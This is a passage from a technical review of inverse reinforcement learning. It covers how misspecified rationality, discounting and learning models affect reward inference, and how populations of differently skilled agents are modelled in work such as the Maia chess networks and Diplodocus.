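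None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate find the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, since modellers often choose its value rather arbitrarily. It arises because the shaping terms, which leave behaviour unchanged, depend on the discount factor. Suppose the observer of the pupil who studies 73 per cent of the time assumes γ = 0.5 when the true value is 0.9. The observer could infer a reward of 11 for studying and −20 for having passed, which fits the behaviour because it makes studying worth 11 − 0.5 × 20 = 1. At the true discount factor, the same reward makes studying worth 11 − 0.9 × 20 = −7, which implies that the pupil should watch television.

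These results treat an inferred reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, so they don't measure how bad a small error is. Joey Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward parameters (described in *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025).

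### People who discount inconsistently

People's mistakes over time may not resemble noise. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps ahead a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising at the next step and 30 for the benefit a step later. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. Once the person has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better, a kind of reversal that only exponential discounting rules out.

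Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent that deal with the reversal differently. A resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, keeping to its original plan. A naive agent buys it expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy the membership. Each has a Boltzmann version, which applies a softmax to the corresponding action-values.

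At temperature 1, the naive version buys the membership with probability 0.73 and then exercises with probability 0.27. Suppose an observer assumes exponential discounting and knows that going home has a reward of 0. The observer would then infer from the low rate of exercise that exercising isn't worthwhile, so the membership has no use. The observer can explain the purchases only by concluding that this person likes buying memberships and gets a reward of 1 from each purchase, when the actual reward is −1.

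Knowing exactly how the person discounts would prevent that mistake, but someone advising a hyperbolic discounter still couldn't work out from behaviour alone what a consistent person with the same tastes would do. Skalse and Abate consider tasks that must end after a limited number of steps and in which at least one action affects where the agent goes. In any such task, for any true reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour in the hyperbolic agent but has different optimal policies for an exponential discounter. The only exception is when both agents give the same weight to a reward one step ahead.

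### Overestimating and underestimating rationality

In theory, a wrong β is the only harmless error in the Boltzmann-rational model. With unlimited data and no prior limits on the size of the rewards, it only makes the inferred rewards larger or smaller. Neither condition holds in practice, so it matters whether the assumed β is too high or too low.

For example, suppose an observer knows that one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. The person's true β is 1, so they choose the better option 73 per cent of the time. In about one in eight sets of five choices, they will choose the worse option at least three times. If they choose it exactly three times, an observer who assumes the correct β gets odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. An observer who assumes β = 10 gets odds of 22,000 to 1. An observer who assumes β = 0.1 gets odds of 1.1 to 1, and so stays undecided,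 and a few more choices can settle which option is better.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of a wrong β in small grid worlds. Their method estimates a probability distribution over the optimal action-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it. They picked four values of β that produced distinct behaviour, ranging from random to optimal, and ran the method on each kind of demonstrator assuming each of the four values, with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They compared the probability that the learner gave to the truly optimal action with the demonstrator's own probability for it, so the test concerns predicted behaviour more directly than the inferred rewards. When demonstrations were scarce, the method did best if it assumed the demonstrator was less rational than it was.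 Across the experiment, slightly underestimating β appeared to do better than overestimating it.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry and measured its effect on decisions. They also used grid worlds, with 1,000 candidate rewards that depended on the colours of the squares. A simulated person could demonstrate a route, choose between two routes, or stop a robot partway along one. The "fitted" method first estimated β from five responses for each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. The "default" method set β to 1. For each method, they measured how much true reward a robot would lose by optimising the average inferred reward.

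When people were very noisy, the default method lost much more than the fitted one, which did about as well as a method given the true β. When people were less noisy than the default assumed, the wrong assumption did little harm. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if someone makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also claim that if someone chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at every β. Their proof omits the denominator of the softmax, and the claim is not true in general. For example, if someone picks the best of three options worth 1, 0.9 and 0, rewards of 1, 0 and 0 make that choice more probable than the true rewards do at any positive β.

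They next gave the simulated people systematic biases that no value of β can reproduce exactly:

- Myopic people used too low a discount factor.
- People with an extremal bias attended too much to the most intense moments of a route.
- Optimistic people overestimated the probability of good outcomes, and pessimistic people underestimated it.

Fitting β reduced the loss for the first two biases, though often much less than knowing the exact bias did. It didn't help with optimism or pessimism. A myopic person's fitted β was about the same whatever the reward, so calibrating on known rewards carried over to new ones, but an optimistic person's fitted β varied with the reward. The method failed when the biases were severe. With extreme optimism, no reward came close to explaining the behaviour. With extreme myopia (a discount factor of 0.1), the Boltzmann model could fit the behaviour well, but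 many different rewards fitted it equally well.

The best value of β also depends on the kind of feedback people give. In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations difficult with controls that slipped. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Fitting β on four of the rewards improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations, but made little difference with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the system chose which kind of question to ask, because a wrong β then makes it request unreliable answers as well as misread them. In simulations, demonstrations gave more information than comparisons when people were highly rational, but less when they were noisy. A noisy demonstrator can take many routes that reveal nothing about the reward, while a well-chosen comparison offers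 only two routes, both informative.

Seven people is a small sample, and the calibration depends on people pursuing a reward that the researcher gives them. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in many settings. In those settings, the results still support choosing a β on the low side.

### Letting β vary

A person may be careful in some situations and careless in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the constant β with a function β(s) of the state. If c(s) is the cost of passing through state s, the probability of a route becomes

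P(route) ∝ exp( −Σ β(s) c(s) )

where the sum is over the states on the route. The difficulty is that only the product β(s)c(s) affects behaviour. A junction where a driver is careless looks exactly like one where little is at stake.

Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share the same costs but differ in skill, and to make both β and c weighted sums of known features. Data from one person might determine the two factors, but not which of them is the cost. Adding a second person with different skill identifies the cost, because it is the only factor they share. The restriction to known features is essential because if β and c could take any values in each state, one could double the cost at a junction, halve everyone's β there, and leave all the predictions unchanged. Lerner planned to test the model on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked but did not run those experiments.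 The only result is that the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents in a small grid world.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β between individual judgements. They train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and want choices that reflect a known cognitive bias to count for less. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects such a bias. The comparison then gets

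β = σ( k(θ − D) )

where σ is the logistic function, θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the Bradley–Terry model, β multiplies the difference between the two answers' rewards, so a comparison with β near zero has almost no influence.

They simulated biased raters using two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific description to be more probable than a general one that includes it. For each question, the simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times as often as the unbiased one. On the larger set, of about 29,000 questions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time before training. Training with β fixed at 1 reduced this to 1.8 per cent. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better, nor did random values. Adjusting β for each comparison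 raised the share of unbiased answers to 67.6 per cent.

As the theory predicts, every fixed β fails. When most choices are wrong, changing a β shared by all choices changes the size of the inferred preference but not its direction. Letting β vary between choices can reverse the direction. If biased choices get a β of 0.1 and unbiased ones 0.9, three biased choices have a combined weight of 0.3 against 0.9 for a single unbiased one, and the reward model learns to score the unbiased answer higher.

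The method depends on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with over 85 per cent accuracy, the adjustment improved the result by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types with accuracy below 55 per cent, it improved the result by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also chose k and θ using questions with known correct answers. Since β depends on which answer the rater chose, the judge's assessment of the answers partly replaces the rater's. This is reasonable for a probability puzzle with a correct answer but would be harder to defend for a matter of taste, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism.

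### Learning the mistakes from examples

Another approach is to learn how people make mistakes from cases where their rewards are known, as Rohin Shah and colleagues did in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Schwarzer and colleagues describe the algorithm closest to their own. It trains a neural network, whose structure imitates value iteration, to predict a person's policy from their reward. Given a new person's policy, it then searches for the reward that makes the network predict that policy. The method needs a full policy as input, and researchers have applied it only to problems small enough to list every state in a table.

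Schwarzer and colleagues' own method, supervised reward inference, trains a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, without a model of the person. The training data consist of many tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. Given the behaviour and a state s, the network predicts r(s), and training minimises the squared error.

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the prediction converges to the average reward given the observed behaviour. A policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy that maximises return under this average reward also maximises the average return over all the rewards that remain possible. The guarantee holds for any kind of behaviour, provided that behaviour relates to reward in the same way for new people as for the people in the training data.

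Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks, mostly with 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. They scored results on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. In one experiment the task was to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the demonstrator only gestured towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the demonstrator, or assumed it was close to optimal, scored zero or less.

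Other demonstrators reached for the wrong place every time, in the extreme case a mirror image of the goal. A Boltzmann model would infer that they wanted to reach that place. The trained network can learn to reverse the error completely, and it did better with consistent errors of this kind than with very noisy demonstrations, since it can't restore information that noise has destroyed. For a Boltzmann model, systematic errors are the greater problem because they can ruin its inference, while random slips are harmless in the long run.

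The method needs a lot of labelled data for difficult tasks. With demonstrators who circled the wrong place, cutting the data to 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task reduced the score from 0.93 to 0.50 on a simple reaching task and from 0.78 to 0.02 on the pick-and-place task. The method also sometimes inferred false rewards in regions without labelled states, and a robot trained to maximise the inferred reward could exploit them.

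Schwarzer and colleagues also compared a version of their direct method with the algorithms of Shah and colleagues, using Shah and colleagues' grid-world test. The test has six kinds of biased planner, each with and without Boltzmann noise. With 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards, the direct method came close to the maximum score in every case and did at least as well as the algorithm that first learns a planner.

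Known rewards supply the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. They let a researcher distinguish someone who wants to reach a place from someone who wants to avoid it and consistently fails. But people may make different mistakes when pursuing a goal the researcher assigned than when pursuing their own, and the researcher can't check this without knowing their real goals.

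### Observing an agent that is still learning

A learner's mistakes change over time, so no fixed pattern describes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. A recommendation system sees what they watch but not how much they enjoy it, and has to estimate their rewards while they are still learning what they like.

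One way to describe the learner is by its regret, the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. A learner has vanishing regret if its regret over T steps, divided by T, approaches zero as T grows. This is a weak assumption that many learning methods satisfy.

If the learner's regret vanishes, an observer can identify a good action by guessing that the learner's previous action has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that optimises these guesses loses at most 1 more than the learner over T steps. With several states, the observer remembers the learner's previous action in each, and the extra loss is at most the number of states. The guessed reward only encodes the learner's latest behaviour, so for this purpose the observer could equally well copy the learner's actions.

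The rest of the reward remains unknown. Suppose the learner takes the first action every time. It has no regret whether only that action is valuable or all the actions are equally valuable. Any estimate must be wrong by a fixed amount under at least one of these rewards, so the observer's total error can grow in proportion to T. In this example, the observer also cannot recover the Boltzmann policy that the true rewards would produce.

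An observer can recover more from a learner that follows a softmax over its current reward estimates r̂ₜ, with a known β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that these estimates converge to the truth:

Σₜ maxₐ |r̂ₜ(a) − r(a)| ≤ f(T)

where f(T) grows more slowly than T. Their averaging strategy calculates pₜ(a), the share of all earlier choices that went to action a, and treats these shares as if they came from a single Boltzmann policy. With n actions, the estimate is

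Rₜ(a) = (1/β) [ log pₜ(a) − (1/n) Σ_b log pₜ(b) ] + C/n

where C is the sum of all the rewards. Choices reveal only differences between rewards, so fixing C removes the remaining ambiguity.

The strategy keeps the learner's early mistakes in the data, but they make up a smaller share as the learner takes more steps. For example, let β be 1 and the true rewards of two actions be 1 and 0, and suppose the learner's estimate of the difference between them at step t is 1 − 1/√t. Ignoring random variation in its choices, the learner takes the better action in about 69 per cent of the first 100 steps, from which the strategy gives an estimate of 0.81 for the difference. After 10,000 steps, the share is 72.7 per cent and the strategy's estimate is 0.98.

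The observer's error comes from chance variation in the learner's choices and from the learner's errors. If f(T) grows as √T, each contributes a total error of about order √T, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so the average error per step approaches zero. However, the bound is divided by the smallest probability of any action. At β = 1, an action worth 10 less than the best has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the bound may be too loose to be useful until the record is very long.

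| What the observer tries to recover | Learner with vanishing regret | Learner converging to a Boltzmann policy |
|---|---|---|
| A best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| The Boltzmann policy for the true rewards | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| All the values, up to a constant in each state | Impossible in general | Possible |

The entries are the same for one state and for many, though with many states the guarantee for values gives less weight to states the learner rarely visits. For a single repeated choice, recovering all the values implies recovering a best action, so it is odd that the first is listed as possible and the second only as conjectured. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best, and the KL divergence between the estimated and true Boltzmann policies is at most 2βe. The averaging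 strategy therefore already gives vanishing average errors for all three. The conjecture would add a better rate, with a total KL divergence of order β√(nT) and no penalty for actions the learner rarely takes.

The difference between the two learners comes from whether they keep making mistakes. A Boltzmann learner with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1 loses an average of 0.27 per step indefinitely, so it doesn't have vanishing regret. Those mistakes reveal how bad the worse action is, and a learner that stops making them provides no further information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that the Boltzmann learner is not a good model of a person with limited abilities, because it must eventually estimate every value perfectly.

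### Two models of how the learner improves

An observer who knows how a learner updates its policy can also use the changes in its behaviour. In 2019, Alexis Jacq and colleagues assumed soft policy improvement. At each stage, the learner works out the soft action-values of its current policy πₖ, and adopts the Boltzmann policy for those values:

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ exp( Q_soft^πₖ(s,a)/τ )

The logarithm of the new policy therefore gives the action-values of the old one, up to a constant v(s) in each state. Substituting these into the Bellman equation for the old policy gives the reward:

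r(s,a) = τ log πₖ₊₁(a|s) + γτ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) D(πₖ‖πₖ₊₁)(s′) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here D(πₖ‖πₖ₊₁)(s′) is the KL divergence between πₖ and πₖ₊₁ in state s′. Without this term, the equation is Cao and colleagues' formula for a soft-optimal agent. The term corrects for the learner having judged its actions by its policy at the time, and is zero once the learner stops changing. We can still choose v freely, so watching the learner improve under this model doesn't remove the usual ambiguity.

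In 2020, Giorgia Ramponi and colleagues instead assumed that the learner takes gradient steps on a directly parameterised policy:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η ∇J(θₖ)

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the gradient is linear in the weights, so an observer who sees the parameters before and after each step can estimate the weights by least squares. An observer who sees only actions must first estimate each policy, for example by behaviour cloning. An unknown but constant learning rate η affects only the scale of the estimated reward.

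The gradient model can correct for how rarely an agent takes an action. In Mei and Osband's three-armed example, the agent's preference for the second-best arm rose faster than its preference for the best one, because it pulled the best arm less often. Dividing each rate of increase by the arm's probability gives advantages of 0.85 for the best arm and 0.76 for the second-best, which puts them in the right order.

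The two models can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose an agent choosing between two actions takes the first one 10 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of the time after one update. Under soft policy improvement, the new policy reflects the rewards, so at temperature 1 the first action is worth 1.39 less than the second (log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39). Under the gradient model, the first action must be the better one, because its probability rose. Another update would distinguish the two explanations. For a single decision with fixed rewards, soft policy improvement is complete after one step, so the probability stays at 20 per cent, whereas a gradient learner continues to raise it.

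## Modelling a population of different agents

Both models of a learner assume that one agent produced all the data. If the data come from several agents, an action's share can rise from 10 to 20 per cent without any of them learning, because more of the agents who favour it are present.

Suppose three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0. Half the agents in a group choose at random, and the other half always choose the best action, so the actions have overall frequencies of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A Boltzmann policy can't produce these frequencies at any inverse temperature β, because it takes the action worth 1 more often than the action worth 0 when β is positive, and takes all three equally often when β = 0. The best fit is β = 0.83, which gives frequencies of 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12.

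A directly parameterised policy can match the frequencies exactly, with preferences of log 4, 0 and 0, but it still mispredicts individuals. Experts choose the best action three times as often as random choosers do, so an agent who has just chosen it is an expert with probability 3/4. This agent will choose it again with probability 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 5/6, but a policy that ignores the agent's past predicts 2/3.

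| Model of the group | Probabilities of the three actions | How often the most probable action is right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann policy, β = 0.83 | 0.62, 0.27, 0.12 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Directly parameterised policy | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 67% | 0.87 |
| Separate policy for each type, types known | 1, 0, 0 or 1/3 each | 67% | 0.55 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the agent's action. Knowing the agents' types reduces this loss by more than a third, but the top guess is correct equally often under all three models. Reporting only the accuracy of the top guess can therefore hide most of the benefit of modelling differences between agents.

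To capture the group, a model needs either a hidden type for each agent or a record of the agent's past actions. Those actions are evidence about the agent's type, just as four mornings on route A were evidence about the commuter's policy. Types can also vary continuously. In another of Laidlaw and Dragan's examples, an agent repeatedly carries apples from a tree to a basket, walking round an obstacle each way. Two hidden numbers describe its type, one for the direction it takes on the way out and one for the way back. Given a few of the agent's moves, the model predicts that it will keep to the same side.

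### Clustering demonstrators by their goals

One way to supply types is to give each its own reward. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, consider a set of recorded trajectories without labels to show what each agent was trying to do. They assume K possible intentions, where intention j has reward weights θⱼ and accounts for a share ρⱼ of the trajectories. Their method is expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current rewards to estimate the probability that trajectory i came from intention j:

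zᵢⱼ ∝ ρⱼ Π π_θⱼ(a|s)

The product is over the actions in the trajectory. The other step sets each ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over the trajectories and re-estimates each θⱼ by inverse reinforcement learning, weighting trajectory i by zᵢⱼ. In the three-action example, if the two policies are known and the types start out equally likely, an agent that makes the best choice three times in a row is an expert with probability 27/28, and an agent that makes any other choice cannot be an expert.

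Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give each intention a self-consistent Boltzmann policy with β fixed at 0.5. They said they didn't know whether the recursion for this policy would converge over an infinite horizon, and stopped after 100 iterations. Asadi and Littman later showed that such a recursion can have more than one solution.

The first test of the method used a five-by-five grid with puddles. Five trajectories came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The method could use up to five clusters but found only two distinct policies, and the other three clusters were copies of these. It assigned the clear trajectories correctly and split the ambiguous ones between clusters.

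In a driving simulator, one person imitated four driving styles, from a safe driver to one who hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. The task was to infer what a new driver wanted from a short recording, then drive accordingly. Clustering the earlier recordings worked much better than ignoring them, and better than treating them all as one driver's. The test favoured clustering, because the styles were deliberately very different and the new driver used one of the four.

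The modeller has to choose K, the number of clusters, although the grid experiment suggests that choosing too many may do little harm. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the number of clusters grow with the data. EM's result also depends on its starting point, and Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, start it from a clustering of the trajectories' features. A hierarchical prior like those of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf is an alternative to clusters that lets demonstrators have different but related rewards.

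Similar problems arise when the rewards are recorded but people respond differently to the same action. Chen, Song and Jordan (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data*, fitted a single linear action-value function to hospital records of patients with sepsis. The distribution of its errors had two peaks, near −4 and 4, which suggests two groups of patients whom the function fitted equally badly. Their method gives each patient separate coefficients and penalises pairwise differences between them, so that similar patients merge into groups. The data determine the number of groups, and the errors from this method had a single peak near zero. With N patients observed for T steps each, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(NT), so longer records can make up for having few patients.

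### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Demonstrators may share a goal but pursue it with different skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume a shared reward θ·f(s,a), where f lists the features of an action. Demonstrator i perceives this reward as (θ + εᵢ)·f, where εᵢ is its bias, and follows the soft-optimal policy for the perceived reward with inverse temperature βᵢ, called its precision. Unlike the clustering method, theirs requires knowing which demonstrations came from the same source.

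If an observer ignores these differences, the soft-optimal policy fitted to the pooled data earns only the demonstrators' average reward. In the three-action example, experts earn 2 and random choosers earn 1 on average, and the fitted policy, with β = 0.83, earns exactly 1.5.

IRLEED estimates the shared reward parameters θ and each demonstrator's bias εᵢ and precision βᵢ together by maximum likelihood. It fits εᵢ to demonstrator i's behaviour and θ to everyone's, giving more weight to precise demonstrators. Precision here means consistency, so someone who makes the same mistake every time also gets a large weight, and εᵢ has to account for that mistake.

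In a grid world with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policies got on average 30 per cent more reward than those of ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This test favoured IRLEED because the demonstrators followed the model it assumes. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with three demonstrators who were both biased and noisy, IRLEED got 1.28 times the best demonstrator's reward, while IQ, the same underlying algorithm without expertise estimates, got 0.68 times. When all the demonstrators were good, the two methods did about equally well.

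Knowing in advance which demonstrator is good would still be better. In a simulated hopping task, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined one trajectory each from an expert, a partly trained policy and a barely trained one. IRLEED learned more from the mixture than IQ did, but less than either method learned from the expert's trajectory alone.

### One policy for every level of skill

Separate parameters for every agent become impractical in a large population. A shared policy network can instead take the agent's type as an input. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this for simulated markets. Each agent maximises its profit minus a penalty:

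λᵢ D(π‖q)

where q is the agent's prior tendency to take each action and λᵢ sets how strongly it holds to that tendency. An agent with a small λᵢ is highly skilled, while one with a large λᵢ acts mostly on habit. The penalty makes λᵢ a temperature, and if q is uniform and everyone has the same λ, the model approximates a quantal response equilibrium. The network outputs preferences, as a directly parameterised policy does, but training pushes them towards the soft-optimal ones.

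Evans and Ganesh draw each λᵢ from a normal distribution and calibrate only its mean and spread, so a market of 100 agents has two parameters to calibrate instead of 100. The agents train against each other with their limitations in place, because the best reply to a fallible opponent can differ from the best reply to a perfect one. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that has trained only against perfect opponents plays at random and never learns to exploit someone who always plays scissors.

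They compared the model with laboratory experiments, measuring the error on held-out data.

| Experiment | Participants | Error of the rational solution | Error of ordinary reinforcement learning | Error with varying skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering scarce stock | 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Two competing producers | 64 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Three competing producers | 66 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
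| Forecasting a market price | 36 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In the stock experiment, for example, the rational choice was to request the maximum of 100 units, but most requests were between 60 and 80. The best-fitting spread of skill was never zero, which Evans and Ganesh take as evidence that people differ. That evidence is indirect, because the comparison uses the distribution of choices across the group, and a population whose members each vary from round to round could produce much the same distribution. Following individuals over time would separate the two explanations, as the 5/6 does in the three-action example.

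Chess offers far more data about individuals, and players have ratings that measure their skill. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75 per cent of the time. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that the natural ways of weakening a strong chess program to imitate weaker players don't match particular levels of human skill. In later tests, weakening the program Stockfish made it no better at predicting the moves of players rated up to 1600. Three settings, from weak to strong, predicted 36.2, 36.0 and 36.9 per cent of those moves.

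The 2020 paper introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks trained to predict human chess moves, one for each band of ratings from 1100 to 1900. Because each network is trained separately, their predictions can be inconsistent across levels. For example, they may predict that players at one level find a good move, those at the next level miss it, and those above find it again.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs and was trained on 169 million games. Averaged over three skill groups, the new network predicted 53.3 per cent of moves, compared with 51.4 per cent for the best single Maia network. Consistency improved more, with the probability of the correct move rising steadily with the player's rating in 27 per cent of positions, compared with 1 per cent for the separate networks. Changing the rating of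 the player to move altered the predicted move up to 22 per cent of the time, while changing the opponent's rating altered it at most 6 per cent.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which also receives the seven previous positions. Under the rules of chess, earlier moves are almost irrelevant to good play, but they show what a player is planning and where their weaknesses are. On 884,049 positions from fast games, Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1 per cent of moves and Maia-2 52.0 per cent. Maia-3 also has a different design and more parameters, so the history accounts for only part of the improvement.

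### From skill groups to individual players

Two players with the same rating can have very different habits, and learning those habits from scratch takes a lot of data. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) summarises earlier attempts to retrain Maia for one player at a time. Retraining raised accuracy by four to five percentage points when there were at least 5,000 games per player, but with about 1,000 games it didn't help, and the original Maia was often better.

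*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents Maia4All, which needs far less data. It first learns a list of numbers to describe each of a set of prototype players with long records. It then matches a new player to the prototypes to get an initial description, which it adjusts using as few as 20 games. Most of the information comes from the prototypes, so the model needs only enough of the new player's games to identify which prototypes the player resembles.

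The more similar two types are, the more data it takes to tell them apart. Experts and random choosers are easy to distinguish, because three best choices in a row give odds of 27 to 1 in favour of the expert. But suppose one type takes an action 60 per cent of the time and another takes it 50 per cent. Each choice by an agent of the first type then adds only 0.02 to the log-odds on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 150 choices.

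Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a model captures an individual. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises its use because people vary their moves, and a single best guess can't represent that variation. For Maia-2, Tang and colleagues also reported perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which takes account of the model's probabilities, not only its top choice. Maia-2's perplexity was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best Maia network (lower is better).

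### Reweighting an imitation policy by value

A policy that imitates a group can play better or worse than the group's members. Choosing the group's most common move removes mistakes that only a few players make. In the three-action example, an agent that always takes the most common action plays like an expert, although half the group chooses at random. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, report that the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate for this reason. The strongest network appeared to play worse than the players it imitates, except in the very fastest games. Strong players look several moves ahead, and it is hard for a network to copy the results of that calculation without doing it.

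Their remedy, piKL, combines the imitation policy with action-values:

π(a|s) ∝ π_human(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

A KL penalty, as used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, can keep a policy close to a cloned human policy. The best policy under this penalty adds Q/λ to the cloned policy's log-probabilities and renormalises, where Q is the value of an action and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose players choose a familiar move worth 0 in 70 per cent of cases and a better one worth 1 in 30 per cent. The better move's probability rises only to 0.32 with λ = 10, but it reaches 0.54 with λ = 1 and exceeds 0.999 with λ = 0.1.

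In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a tree search that approximates this kind of policy. It raised the accuracy of the Maia networks from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent for players rated around 1100, and from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for players rated around 1900. The best weight on value rose with the players' rating, which suggests that stronger players calculate more or respond to smaller differences in value.

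Carlson's Matilda extends the combination to the strongest players. It leaves Maia-3 unchanged and uses values from a chess engine to learn adjustments to the preferences for Maia-3's 16 most probable moves. The average loss fell by less than 1 per cent for players rated below 2800, by 4 per cent for those rated 2800 to 2900 and by 22 per cent for those above 3000. The gain was smallest below 2800 partly because engine values were available there only for slower games, which made up about 6 per cent of the data. Adding a list of 32 numbers to represent each player's style reduced the loss by a further 0.3 to 1.5 per cent.

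Carlson also found that, before filtering, between 76 and 98 per cent of the data for players above 3000 came from computer programs or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. A single policy fitted to that unfiltered data would mostly have described machines.

A single λ gives everyone the same balance between habit and calculation. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lets λ vary between players. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need each other's help, and in the no-press version they can't talk. The program, Diplodocus, plans as if each player's λ were equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. It chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001, so it plays strongly while expecting others to play more like typical people. It uses a separate set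 of values on the first turn.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among players with at least five games. They scored 27 and 26 per cent on average; an equal share would be 14 per cent. A program trained to play the best reply to a cloned human policy scored 23 per cent, and one that learned without human data scored 13 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the tournament doesn't establish that varying λ was better than replying to the cloned policy. The gap was clearer in separate games among programs, where the Diplodocus versions scored 28 or 29 per cent and the best-reply program scored 18 per cent.

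Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that each value of λ may represent a type of player, or that the mixture may simply allow more serious mistakes than any single λ does. For example, suppose half the choices use λ = 0.1 and half use λ = 10, with two actions and a uniform imitation policy. An action that is worse by 1 then has a 24 per cent chance of being chosen, and one that is worse by 10 still has a 13 per cent chance. A single λ that matched the 24 per cent would give the larger mistake a chance of about 1 in 116,000. Diplodocus used the same distribution for every player throughout the later turns, without learning which players were careful, so its success fits either interpretation.

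The combination has also worked for assistants. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a house in Minecraft without telling it which house the person wanted. There were more than 10^400 possible houses, too many to cluster people by goal. Instead, the model of the person takes the intended house as an input, and the assistant infers the house from what the person builds.

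Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of the person and found that the best ones used piKL. They note that earlier models, which relied on planning or reinforcement learning alone, can differ greatly from real behaviour. In tests with an imitation-based model of the person, the assistant reduced the model's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71 to 80 per cent. It also significantly reduced the number of actions real people needed.

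### Telling goals from skill

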